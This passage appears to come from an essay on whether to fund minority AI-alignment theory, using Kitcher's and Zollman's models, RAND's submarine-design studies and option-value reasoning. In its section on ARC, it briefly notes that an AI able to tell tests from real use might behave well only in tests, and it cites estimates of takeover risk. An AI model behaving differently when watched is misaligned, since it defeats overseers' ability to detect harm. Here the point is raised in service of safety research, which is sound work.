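| On the first method | On the second | Chance the first succeeds | Chance the second succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 58.7% | 3.6% | 62.3% |
| 18 | 2 | 58.4% | 6.6% | 65.0% |
| 13 | 7 | 55.5% | 15.1% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 51.9% | 17.3% | 69.2% |

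The twentieth person on the first method adds only 0.24 percentage points. The same person working alone on the second would add 3.6 points, about fifteen times as much, even though the second method is only a third as promising. Kitcher's formula for the best number of researchers on the first method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the total number. Here it gives 12.7, so the best split is 13 and 7. Assigning at least one researcher to the second method would be worthwhile even if its p were only 1.5 per cent.

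This comparison overstates the case for the second method, because Kitcher's chemists have only two to choose from. In a real field, the twentieth researcher could move to any of dozens of neglected ideas. The model gives that researcher a reason to leave the popular method, but not to choose agent foundations over the other neglected ideas.

The first person to join a programme may also add very little. Kitcher considers methods that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of people. Suppose that each method now needs ten people to reach its full potential, and that its chance of success follows the S-shaped curve he uses for such cases. The first person on the second method adds 0.6 percentage points and the fifth adds 3. Cutting that method from five people to one would reduce its chance of success from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If theoretical research works like this, a programme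 can lose most of its value well before it goes dormant. Work on tiling agents may already have lost most of its value, since Arb Research could name only one researcher working on it.

Kitcher's argument doesn't require anyone to think the minority is right. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, yet the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory that they drift. Geologists accepted a version of it in the 1960s. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until he died and was wrong. Kitcher thinks the scientific community was better off with both men, even if each was being unreasonable.

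### Credit as an incentive

Few people will work on a method they think is worse just because doing so helps the community. Kitcher suggests that selfishness might help. Suppose the 20 researchers all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all 20 use the first method, each has a 2.9 per cent chance of the prize, while the first person to switch to the second method would have a 3.6 per cent chance. A second person would also gain by switching, but a third would not. Selfish researchers therefore end up with 18 on the first method and 2 on the second, which is better for the community than having everyone on the first but well short of the best split.

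Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes a week later. Strevens explains this rule as a way to divide researchers among programmes so that society benefits most. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards people by how much they raise their project's chance of success. In the example above, Marge would produce exactly the best split, because people would move until an extra person was worth about the same on either method. Strevens argues that rewarding only the first to finish comes close to the best split in many cases.

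Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that scientists in these models know exactly what everyone else is working on. They simulated 500 scientists under Marge, choosing between two equally valuable projects, one harder than the other. When the scientists could see all their colleagues' choices, most worked on the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see only half the full distance, most chose the easier project, and below about 30 per cent nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see only a few colleagues presumably all make the same mistake of thinking the easy project still needs people.

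The result can therefore reverse when one assumption changes. Other models of how scientists divide their work have had similar problems. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that an earlier simulation by Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown a benefit from dividing labour, and that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy.

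Scientific credit is also shared more evenly in practice than the priority rule suggests. Stein (2021) studied races between teams in structural biology and found that the losers received 20 per cent fewer citations but were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish. If losers still get most of the credit, researchers have less reason to leave a crowded subject. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking one another's findings, since the second person to obtain a result gets little or nothing. A theorist who records why an attempted fix for the tiling problem failed can expect similarly little credit. Kevin Zollman, who built an economic model of these incentives, reached mixed conclusions about them in a talk, *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016).

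Kitcher explicitly assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. For agent foundations, this is the most doubtful assumption, because nobody can award a prize for solving the tiling-agents problem until people agree on what would solve it.

The need for a critical mass makes the incentives worse. In the S-shaped example, moving ten of the 20 researchers to the second method would raise the community's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent without reducing the first method's chance. But a researcher who moved alone would cut their own chance of the prize from 3 to 0.6 per cent. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move a whole group, but with these numbers that would also fail, because ten people who moved together would each have only a 2 per cent chance. A funder who cares only about getting the answer would have to pay them to move. Anyone hoping that individuals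 will restart a dormant programme one by one would face the same difficulty.

### Sharing bad luck

A research community can start with a sensible division of labour and lose it by accident. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a model by two economists in which researchers choose repeatedly between options, learning from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. They test only the option they currently think best, so if they all give up on an option, nobody collects the evidence that could change their minds.

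Suppose a standard treatment is known to cure half of patients, and a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. Five doctors are mildly hopeful about the new treatment, as if each had already seen it cure six patients out of ten. Each tries it on ten more patients, and will continue only if it has cured at least half of all the patients the doctor knows about, including the ten imaginary ones.

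If the doctors share their results, they all know about the same 50 new patients. There is a 3 per cent chance that 23 or fewer recover, in which case all five doctors drop the better treatment at once and never learn of their mistake. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 5.5 per cent chance of dropping the better treatment, but the chance that all five do so in this first round is about one in two million. The doctors who continue with it can later persuade the others.

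Secrecy also makes the doctors learn more slowly when the news is good. Zollman found this trade-off between speed and reliability throughout his simulations. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), stubbornness works as a substitute for secrecy. A doctor whose initial faith in the new treatment had the weight of evidence from 100 imaginary patients, instead of ten, would keep using it even after the unlucky result. But a community with both stubborn members and poor communication may never agree, however good the evidence becomes.

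Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers, which some doctors in the early twentieth century blamed on bacteria and others on excess acid. A large study by Eddy Palmer in 1954 found no bacteria, and the bacterial theory then had few defenders until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and proved to be largely right. A later survey of the medical literature suggests that most researchers had abandoned the theory before Palmer published, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

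*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that sharing less helps mainly when learning is difficult, because there are few researchers, each collects little evidence and the options are almost equally good. With more people or larger samples, sharing everything is usually at least as good. Real communities seldom know which of these situations they are in. The broader idea that it helps to explore several options for a while has held up better across different models, although *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps people exploring can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

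Agent foundations looks like one of the difficult cases, with a few dozen people and very few decisive results. But Zollman's findings don't support MIRI's policy of private research. He was concerned with researchers dropping a good option too soon, whereas outsiders need to know about failed repairs to avoid repeating them. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, too, the harm came from not knowing who was working on what. Researchers can publish both kinds of information and still be slow to accept one group's verdict on a whole approach.

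### Losses besides future theorems

In these models, a programme's value depends only on its chance of finding an answer, but a programme that never finds one can still be useful to people outside it.

Other researchers can use a minority programme's knowledge of failed paths. In a discussion of how to strengthen agent foundations, the researcher mattmacdermott worries that a busy professor from another subject might build a whole research plan around an idea with a flaw that an inexperienced but well-read alignment researcher would spot immediately. Another participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, thinks that much of the talent now entering alignment is already wasted on redoing existing work. If a programme went dormant, a professor who knew where to look could still find warnings in its papers, but the people who could read a plan and identify the flaw would be gone.

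A field also loses people who can criticise the majority's assumptions. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads the theoretical research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), sorts most current alignment work into three groups: attempts to shape what AI systems learn from training, to stop them from doing harm, and to detect when they have gone wrong. He worries that methods within a group could all fail together. For example, if sufficiently capable systems always learn to do whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the details of training will give them better motives.

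Christiano helped invent one of the most widely used training methods, so critics of the majority don't have to come from a minority programme. But they need to be free to speak. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* that he once voted down a post questioning the field's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical programme MIRI used to support, mostly kept her criticisms of MIRI to herself while it was paying her, although nobody there asked her to. A minority programme is therefore less useful as a critic if it depends on the same funder as the majority.

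The loss of teachers affects outsiders as well as the programme's own students. mattmacdermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist established academics in neighbouring subjects, so that they could look for connections together. Usually the senior person is the one who knows the field, but here it would be the junior one. This would be a cheap way to bring in expertise, but it depends on having junior researchers who have learned the field's problems from someone.

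Finally, a field that has let its minority programmes end has no alternative ready if the majority approach fails. Christiano expects that warnings of such a failure would probably come months or years ahead, not decades. If theorists take as long to train as weapons designers did, the field could not train a new group after the warning came. Whether a minority programme is worth keeping for this reason also depends on what it costs.

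Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much deep expertise a particular programme has. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that much scientific progress comes from small "pockets of deep expertise" that look unimpressive from outside. A group may have solved three parts of a problem but be stuck on the fourth, and so have no complete answer to show. He adds that many people who claim such expertise are mistaken or fraudulent, and suggests that funders make a wide range of specific bets, as venture capitalists do. Venture capitalists also stop funding most of their bets, so the comparison doesn't settle which programmes to keep.

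### Whether agent foundations deserves its place

Kosoy makes the strongest claim for the programme, that its broad goals of developing mathematical theory and tools for understanding agents are "load-bearing for any serious approach to AI alignment". She is more critical of MIRI itself, which she thinks did important work but missed a chance to do much more because it paid too little attention to earlier research, was badly organised and became something of an echo chamber.

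If Kosoy is right, a field that drops the programme will eventually have to rebuild it. But even if alignment needs a theory of agents, existing work, such as proofs about successors, may not lead to one. She also runs a programme of this kind, so she would naturally think it necessary.

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, makes a different argument, about how researchers choose problems. He argues that newcomers who attempt the hard parts of alignment usually have no results after a year. Those who turn to something easier produce results, win grants and attract students, who learn that the easier problems are what the field is about. Wentworth compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this account, the small size of agent foundations is weak evidence about its merit, since a field that selects for quick results would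 neglect it whether or not it was promising. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists clustered on the easy project in a similar way, without any bad motives, because they could not see how many others had chosen it.

Wentworth believes that some people, especially physicists, do make progress on the hard problems. One critic replied that physicists are used to checking their theories by experiment, and that where experiments are not feasible, as in string theory, they have argued for decades over whether the work is worth funding. The critic added that proving theorems about idealised agents can also be streetlighting, because a proof looks rigorous even when its agents barely resemble real AI systems.

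Ngo argues from the history of science that the most reliable advances come from new concepts, such as Newton's and Darwin's, which keep working in situations their inventors never saw. Alignment researchers need such concepts because they want their work to hold for systems far more capable than today's. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently looks for them. More practical work has had unintended side effects. *What just happened?* describes how OpenAI researchers, some motivated by alignment, built a system that answered questions by browsing the web, partly in the hope of making models more honest. Much of that work then went into ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into making AI more capable.

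Ngo concedes that the rival camp made the better forecast. Christiano argued in 2016 that people might build very powerful AI by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and Ngo thinks he was right. Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to understand and align the neural networks that other people will build anyway. This goal is more modest than designing a safe AI from first principles, and it makes the programme's relevance easier to test.

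Ngo's examples come from subjects where a simple theory did exist. Readers objected that intelligence may be too complicated for one, and that a powerful theory of agents could help people build more capable AI as easily as safer AI. Ngo answered the first objection by pointing out that physics must also have looked hopelessly messy before Newton, though he acknowledges that many subjects that looked that way are still messy. He answered the second by saying he had intuitions about why this research favours safety but still had to explain them.

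The best-known argument against the programme is that its own sponsors at MIRI lost hope of significant results in the time available. Kitcher's model shows why time matters. When he applies it to rival theories instead of methods, dividing the community is worthwhile only if p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is now the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. The value of everyone working on the true theory from the start is u₁, and the value of settling the question after dividing the community is u₂. If the leading theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true, its rival has a 40 per cent chance, and u₁ is twice u₂, then p must exceed 40 per cent. A short deadline lowers p, even for someone who finds no fault with the programme's ideas.

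The objection about weak feedback is harder to answer, because it would apply even with plenty of time. Long chains of abstract reasoning tend to go wrong without an outside check to expose errors, and proof-checking software can't test the definitions. Defenders reply that all applied mathematics depends on how well its models fit, and that nobody can yet experiment on superintelligence. That is true, but the shortage of feedback is still harmful even if it is unavoidable.

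Theorists had some feedback available but mostly didn't use it. One sympathetic critic asked why, after a decade of developing mathematics about agents, they had done so little to test it on language models, which have at least been able to imitate agents since 2022. Theorists could test whether a model's internal calculations resemble logical induction, or whether its concepts match those Wentworth's theory predicts. A clear negative result would also be useful, because it would show which parts of the mathematics don't apply. Researchers have begun some of this work on natural abstractions, but have done much less on the older problems.

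An early contributor to the programme, whom a paper on Löbian cooperation credits with its main result, goes further and sees little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI now being developed. This person describes the subject as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The judgement carries some weight because it comes from someone who still loves the work and has no rival programme to promote. However, it concerns present systems and doesn't rule out Ngo's hope that a better theory could explain later ones.

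The arguments in favour show that alignment needs some people working on fundamental theory, but they are less convincing about the particular problems MIRI chose. A reasonable funder could accept most of both sides' arguments and pay for a small group, on condition that it spends part of its time checking whether its mathematics describes real AI systems.

### How others read MIRI's exit

Kosoy writes that when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI had founded the programme and was its best-known advocate, so its opinion counted for more than an outsider's. Its leaders had also seen private research. Outsiders could not examine that research, so they could not tell how much of the pessimism came from failed mathematics and how much from a belief that time was running out.

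The two reasons have very different implications. Failed mathematics would be a reason to avoid those problems even with fifty years to spare, while a short deadline would be a reason to doubt any slow research, including much of other alignment groups' work. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, yet the rest of the field carried on with its own technical work. People who took MIRI's despair as a verdict on agent foundations alone accepted its pessimism about that programme but not about the others.

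If ten funders decline to support a theorist because MIRI gave up, they are all relying on the same judgement. Something similar happens by chance in Zollman's model, when everyone receives the same discouraging news at once and stops testing. Each funder's refusal also makes the programme smaller and less productive, which the next funder may take as further evidence against it.

Kosoy noticed another response, which is to ignore the pessimists because, if they are right, everyone is doomed anyway. This can keep people working, but it doesn't help them choose what to work on. She thinks MIRI's extreme pessimism is overconfident, since people understand AI and agency too poorly to be sure of failure. She would like researchers on these problems to have their own organisations, conferences, training and university laboratories. In her view, they should engage with the rest of AI safety, but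 as a community distinct enough for its members to develop and build on one another's ideas.

### ARC as a backup bet

ARC is an example of a deliberate bet on a minority approach. In the published version of lectures Christiano gave in 2026, Christiano and Wiblin describe its work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods completely fail. Christiano, previously head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, chose to return to ARC although he saw a lot of other urgent work.

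Researchers usually learn how a neural network behaves by running it many times, which is a poor way to find rare catastrophic behaviour. If a system would behave catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million trials will probably miss it, and a system that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only in tests. ARC wants to use the network's internal workings to estimate how often such behaviour would occur, without having to observe it, and then train the network to reduce that estimate.

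Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has an explanation that people or machines could in principle find. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found in their calculations. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

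He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. After allowing for other factors, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. These are one person's guesses about his own project, but they show that someone can rationally devote years to a plan that will probably fail, if the stakes are high enough and few others are working on it.

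Christiano also gives one of the main arguments against the project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, and that a disaster would come from companies applying them badly. In that case a theorist might do more good by helping to apply them well, because a backup helps only if the main plan fails for a reason that the backup avoids.

ARC has partly answered the criticism of weak feedback. According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), its progress sped up after it adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling when estimating a network's outputs. ARC can test this by comparing the accuracy of the two methods for the same amount of computing. It now has a method that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder, because training adds structure that the method has to account for. An ARC researcher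 admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the whole approach is wrong, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

The narrower goal also makes the work easier to share. ARC can ask one academic to extend a result to another type of network and a second to try it on a physics problem, without teaching either the whole programme. If ARC closed, other people could take over those pieces more easily than they could learn the unwritten judgement that tiling research requires.

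ARC's work would not replace agent foundations, though, because even a perfect method of predicting a network's behaviour would not settle how the network should behave. ARC's researcher says that the best current plans rely partly on corrigibility, one of MIRI's old subjects, and partly on an AI's guesses about what its user would want after further thought. The AI would also have to make the world better by the user's eventual standards, without influencing the user to approve of whatever it did. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, because few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to work on it.

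## What it costs to keep a programme minimally alive

Theoretical research is cheap to maintain because it needs salaries, a meeting place and a few students, but no factory or laser. A funder still has to decide how much of a programme to keep, and whether to pay something every year or risk paying more later. Military planners have studied the second decision in detail for nuclear submarine design teams.

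### Four levels of upkeep

The cheapest level is an archive of a programme's papers, interviews with its researchers, recordings of their research calls, and an account of each failed idea and why it failed. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) similarly recommends that submarine builders, whose skills atrophy when they have nothing to design, record good and bad lessons along with the circumstances of each project, because a lesson from one may not apply to the next. In an archive on the tiling-agents problem, the entry "the probabilistic version failed" would be useless unless it also specified which version failed and under what assumptions.

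If five former researchers each spent three months on such an archive, their time would cost $150,000 at $10,000 a month. That rate comes from a reader's response to Demski's appeal for donations, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The reader urged him to offer a $10,000-a-month option and described it as a full alignment researcher's salary. The researchers would also need an outsider to work from their drafts and ask about the gaps, which might cost another $60,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists that amount for Adam Shimi to spend a year moving into alignment research, soon after he finished a doctorate in distributed computing. The archive would then cost about $210,000, paid once. It would save much of the relational knowledge, but nobody could consult it about a theorem proved afterwards.

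Part-time researchers can answer such questions. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who has worked on a mathematical theory of abstraction, needed $12,000 a semester to buy himself out of teaching a course so he could work on AI safety. Five people on those terms would cost only $120,000 a year, because their universities would keep paying most of their salaries. The Canadian neural-network programme was cheap for the same reason.

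Most of MIRI's former theorists have no university salary for a grant to top up. The grants they have received are a poor guide to what it costs to keep them, since Demski had secured none when he appealed for funding, and the network that applied on behalf of several of them received only relatively small amounts. Small donations would not easily fill the gap. The highest option on Demski's donation page was at first $50 a month, and he would have needed 200 donors at that level to reach $10,000 a month. Readers told him to add higher options, and someone promptly took the $500 one.

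Part-time work may also fail to keep the right skills in use. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, reports that both American submarine yards believed their designers began to lose proficiency at designing new boats after more than a year supporting existing ones, although the two jobs call for similar training. A theorist who teaches logic all week and thinks about trustworthy successors only on Fridays may lose research skills in much the same way.

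A minimal core practises full time and takes students. AFFINE's budgets show what the students cost. Its organisers asked for $179,520 to run their month-long seminar, about $5,100 for each of the 35 people they hoped to bring. With $240,000 in total, they could also have run a minimal fellowship over the following eleven months. One organiser, plex, said this would cover very basic stipends and places at a residential centre in Blackpool for perhaps three to seven people, and would probably miss many of the best applicants. The full fellowship, for about ten people, would have brought the total to $1,616,120, adding roughly $144,000 per fellow to the cost of the seminar.

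The organisers also published estimates that put the seminar alone at 44 per cent of the full plan's value and the minimal fellowship at 70 per cent. On those figures, the $60,000 or so that started the fellowship added almost as much value as the next $1.4 million. After a reader questioned this, plex conceded that the estimates were too high for the tight budget. The first few fellows may well be worth more than the last few, but the organisers are not the best judges of how much more, because they were asking for the money.

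Benson-Tilsen, who had researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, advised donors to fund at least the minimal fellowship. He thought learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, with little feedback, and that much of what people learned in a month might be wasted without further support. Paul Rapoport strongly supported the seminar but worried that a whole year was too ambitious and could burn people out unless the organisers ran it extremely well.

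A minimal core would need paid teachers as well as students. Three experienced researchers at $120,000 and three students at $60,000 would cost $540,000 a year, or about $600,000 with travel and meetings. If each experienced researcher has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces them, there is a 30 per cent chance that all three will be gone within five years. With five experienced researchers the chance falls to 14 per cent, provided that they leave for separate reasons and don't all lose their jobs at once because a single funder loses interest.

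| Level | Approximate cost | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | $210,000, once | Papers, failed ideas and the reasons they failed | Cannot judge new work |
| Five part-time researchers | $120,000 a year | People who can answer questions | No students, and skills may fade |
| Minimal core | $600,000 a year | Daily practice, shared judgement and a mentorship chain | A few departures could end it |
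| Full fellowship | $1.6 million a year | About ten newcomers in training | May train more people than the field can employ |

The archive and core figures are rough estimates, and all of these prices depend on people accepting modest pay. AFFINE's organisers may accept the minimum wage for two months but are unlikely to accept it for twenty years.

### Keeping submarine designers through a gap

In 2005 the US Navy faced several years without a new class of nuclear submarine to design, for the first time since it began building them. It asked RAND whether the shipyards should keep more designers than they had work for, or let the surplus designers go and rebuild the teams later. RAND simulated both choices for the two yards that had designed nuclear submarines. It assumed the next design would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work, like the previous one.

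A yard that rebuilds its workforce has to find recruits, and experienced staff have to train them, so both groups get less done. The design falls behind, and the delay adds work. Based on four earlier programmes, RAND assumed that each 1 per cent of delay added 1 per cent to the cost. In two of these programmes, costs and schedules grew by almost exactly the same percentage, while in the other two costs grew faster.

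| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers kept | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost, including the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost of letting them go and rebuilding | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping them | 10% | 36% |
| Delay avoided | about 3 years | about 7 years |

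These figures are in 2006 dollars and do not discount later spending, although RAND found similar results when it did. In every case RAND tried, keeping people cost no more than rebuilding the workforce, but the saving ranged from nothing to 46 per cent, depending mainly on the yard, the start date and the amount of work. The yards, which stood to receive the money, supplied most of the data on hiring, training and productivity. RAND checked their figures against those of other shipyards.

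RAND's comparison was also less stark than "keep or lose" suggests. Even if Electric Boat kept nobody extra, it would still have had about 400 designers working on other jobs. RAND assumed that either yard could rebuild from whatever level it reached, because the skills it needed would still be available somewhere. In this report's terms, RAND compared a well-prepared revival with a badly prepared one and did not estimate the cost of reinvention. A theoretical programme with one or two active researchers could lose a much larger share of its skilled people than either shipyard.

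The cheapest plan avoided paying designers to wait for work. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) recommended that the Navy seriously consider starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the same work over 20 years. This would have cost 17 per cent less than the best 15-year plan at Electric Boat and 22 per cent less at Newport News. The risk was that the design would be out of date before the first boat went to sea. Alignment theorists can adopt this approach more easily than shipyards because they don't need a navy's order to work on the real problem. For example, three people can keep looking for better conditions for trust between agents, though more slowly than ten would.

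Designers without a real project tend to get poorer practice. RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, a British study from 2005, considered having them work on concepts for boats that nobody would build. Such work occupies only 25 to 50 people. They work with less discipline because they know nothing will come of the design, and they never find out whether it would have worked. Agent foundations research has had the same problem even in its best years.

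The British study also proposed a minimal core of about 200 people, compared with a peak of around 750 during a major design, at about £15 million a year. A few people would be enough in some specialities, but marine and systems engineering might need two dozen each, and every speciality needed both junior and senior staff. The people who lead a whole design take 10 to 15 years to develop. By one count, 18 people once worked in organised agent foundations, and keeping the same proportion of them, just over a quarter, would mean keeping about five. That is only a rough guide, because a group of five, unlike one of 200, cannot lose a few people without losing a speciality.

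By then Britain had already been through a gap of 16 years between two classes of nuclear submarine, the Vanguard and the Astute. Earlier classes had come eight to ten years apart. Design costs for the Astute grew by 112 per cent and the design schedule by 84 per cent. The gap was only one of the causes. The Ministry of Defence had also handed major responsibilities to a contractor that was not ready for them, cut its own staff at the shipyard to four, and expected too much of new design software. RAND's researchers thought it would be difficult to separate these effects.

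Designers from Electric Boat helped the British yard to finish its drawings, so the revival drew on a programme that another country had kept alive. RAND's 2011 review of the Astute programme criticised the ministry for failing to expect the consequences of the gap or to include the cost of rebuilding in its estimates, but did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. The contract set aside about 5 per cent for unforeseen problems, when 10 to 15 per cent would have been normal. Letting a programme lapse can therefore be a reasonable choice, if whoever makes it has estimated the cost of restarting.

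The Navy knew it would need another submarine, and roughly when, because the old ones wear out. A funder of agent foundations has to value a programme that may never be needed, because nobody knows whether alignment will require a theory of trustworthy successors.

### The value of deciding later

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they studied whether to build on wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it ten years later, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value whenever people may learn more about what the valley is worth. This holds even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse. An OECD guide to cost–benefit analysis calls the extra value "quasi-option value" and says it arises when the future is uncertain,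 the action is irreversible, and people have an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a research programme would cost $20 million to complete and has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $100 million, but would otherwise be worth nothing. A funder who must decide today should refuse, because the expected benefit is only $10 million. But if evidence will show in a few years whether the programme is useful, a funder who can wait would pay the $20 million only in the good case and gain $80 million. A 10 per cent chance of that gain is worth $8 million today.

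If the programme lapses irreversibly, the funder loses the whole $8 million. If it could be restarted for an extra $50 million, the good case would still bring a gain of $30 million, and a 10 per cent chance of that is worth $3 million. Keeping the programme alive is then worth the $5 million difference, which is 10 per cent of the extra cost of restarting. Someone who thinks reinvention is easy should therefore pay very little for upkeep, however important the programme might turn out to be.

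Agent foundations may not meet the condition about learning, because evidence may never show whether its theorems matter. If so, waiting gains nothing, and the funder should decide now. Testing the theory on real AI systems improves the research and also makes the option more valuable, because the evidence arrives sooner.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a related theory for business investment, which also counts what an investor gains just by postponing an expense. Their 1994 book includes a model of laying up a project, in which the owner can run it, suspend it and pay for upkeep, reactivate it, or abandon it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two kinds of option value are connected.

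Suppose, for example, that an oil tanker costs $10 million a year to run and $2 million a year to keep at anchor with a skeleton crew. If switching were free, the owner would lay the ship up whenever its yearly revenue fell below $8 million, because running it would then lose more than the $2 million upkeep. But laying it up and bringing it back both cost money, and freight rates may recover. The owner might therefore keep sailing at $7 million and, once the ship was at anchor, wait until it could bring in $9 million before sending it out again. These two thresholds move further apart as freight rates fluctuate more. Similar reasoning can justify paying to keep a ship at anchor when it has no profitable work, if a new one would cost far more than reactivating it.

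In research, running the tanker corresponds to a full programme, and keeping it at anchor corresponds to a minimal core. The model gives some reason to be patient with a programme whose prospects have dipped. It also implies that laying up is pointless when upkeep costs nearly as much as full operation, or when restarting costs nearly as much as beginning again. A group of ten theorists may be close to the first case, because cutting it by nine tenths would leave one person. The analogy fails in other ways too. Theorems about trust have no market price like the freight rates shipowners can check every morning. Researchers kept on in a minimal core may also get bored and take jobs at AI companies.

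### A rule for how much to spend

A simple formula combines these considerations. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no published study.

Suppose that the need for a programme arises at a rate of h per year, so that h = 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. If the programme has been idle for t years when the need arises, the restart penalty is D(1 − e^(−kt)), which rises from zero towards a maximum of D at a speed set by k. With k = 0.2, the penalty reaches 18 per cent of D after one year, 63 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten. The penalty has a maximum because papers and general mathematical training survive a gap of any length. The constant forgetting rates measured in factories do not allow for this. Upkeep costs m per year until the need arises and prevents the penalty entirely. The discount rate is r.

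1. The chance that the need has not yet arisen after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that it arises in a short interval dt is he^(−ht)dt.
2. Discounting multiplies a cost in year t by e^(−rt).
3. The expected cost of letting the programme lapse is the integral of he^(−(h+r)t) × D(1 − e^(−kt)) over all future time. This equals hD[1/(h + r) − 1/(h + r + k)], which simplifies to hDk/[(h + r)(h + r + k)].
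4. The expected cost of upkeep is the integral of me^(−(h+r)t), which equals m/(h + r).
5. Upkeep is cheaper when the second cost is below the first, that is, when m < hDk/(h + r + k).

If h = 0.1, r = 0.03, k = 0.2 and D = $50 million, the limit is about $3 million a year. $50 million would employ 25 people for ten years at $200,000 a year each, which is about what RAND's figures imply for a submarine designer, including overheads. The table shows how the limit changes when one number changes and the others stay the same.

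| Quantity | Starting value | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the need arises (h) | 0.1 | $1.8 million | $4.7 million |
| Discount rate (r) | 0.03 | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Speed at which the penalty grows (k) | 0.2 | $2.2 million | $3.8 million |
| Maximum penalty (D) | $50 million | $1.5 million | $6.1 million |

The size of the penalty matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. The speed of forgetting matters less than one might expect, because if the programme is not needed again for about ten years, most of the loss will have happened by then anyway. The discount rate hardly matters.

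The calculation so far assumes that the programme would help once the need arose. But the field might discover that it needs a theory of agents and that proofs about successors contribute nothing to one. We can allow for this by multiplying D by the chance that the programme would be useful. If that chance is 10 per cent, the limit falls to about $300,000 a year, which would pay for the part-time researchers but only half of the minimal core. The core costs $600,000 a year, so it becomes worthwhile at about 20 per cent.

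These results are too high for a field as small as agent foundations. If ten people could rebuild it in five years, D would be nearer $10 million, and a 10 per cent chance of usefulness would justify only about $60,000 a year. Anyone defending a larger sum has to argue that the delay itself would be harmful, because D should include the harm done while the skills are missing as well as the salaries of the people rebuilding them.

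An archive does better than the other levels under this rule because it is a one-time expense. With D at $50 million and a 10 per cent chance of usefulness, the total expected cost of a lapse is about $2.3 million, so a $210,000 archive pays for itself if it removes 9 per cent of the penalty. With D at $10 million it would have to remove 45 per cent, which is harder but possible if most of the lost time would have gone on repeating old mistakes. Once the archive exists, a funder should count only the remaining penalty when deciding whether to employ people too.

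### When AI leaves little time

If AI systems may soon become powerful enough to make a dormant programme irrelevant, whether the outcome is good or bad, the programme has less time to lose tacit knowledge. After three idle years, the formula puts the restart penalty at 45 per cent of its maximum. Suppose there is a roughly 30 per cent chance each year that the programme becomes irrelevant. This adds 0.3 to the fraction's denominator and lowers the original $3 million limit to about $1.6 million.

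But the need is also likely to come sooner. Researchers who watch AI advance quickly may find out within a few years whether current alignment methods work. If h rises to 0.3 as well, the limit goes back up to $3.6 million. A funder who believes in short timelines therefore has no general reason to spend less on upkeep, unless short timelines also make the programme less likely to be useful, as MIRI's leaders thought they did.

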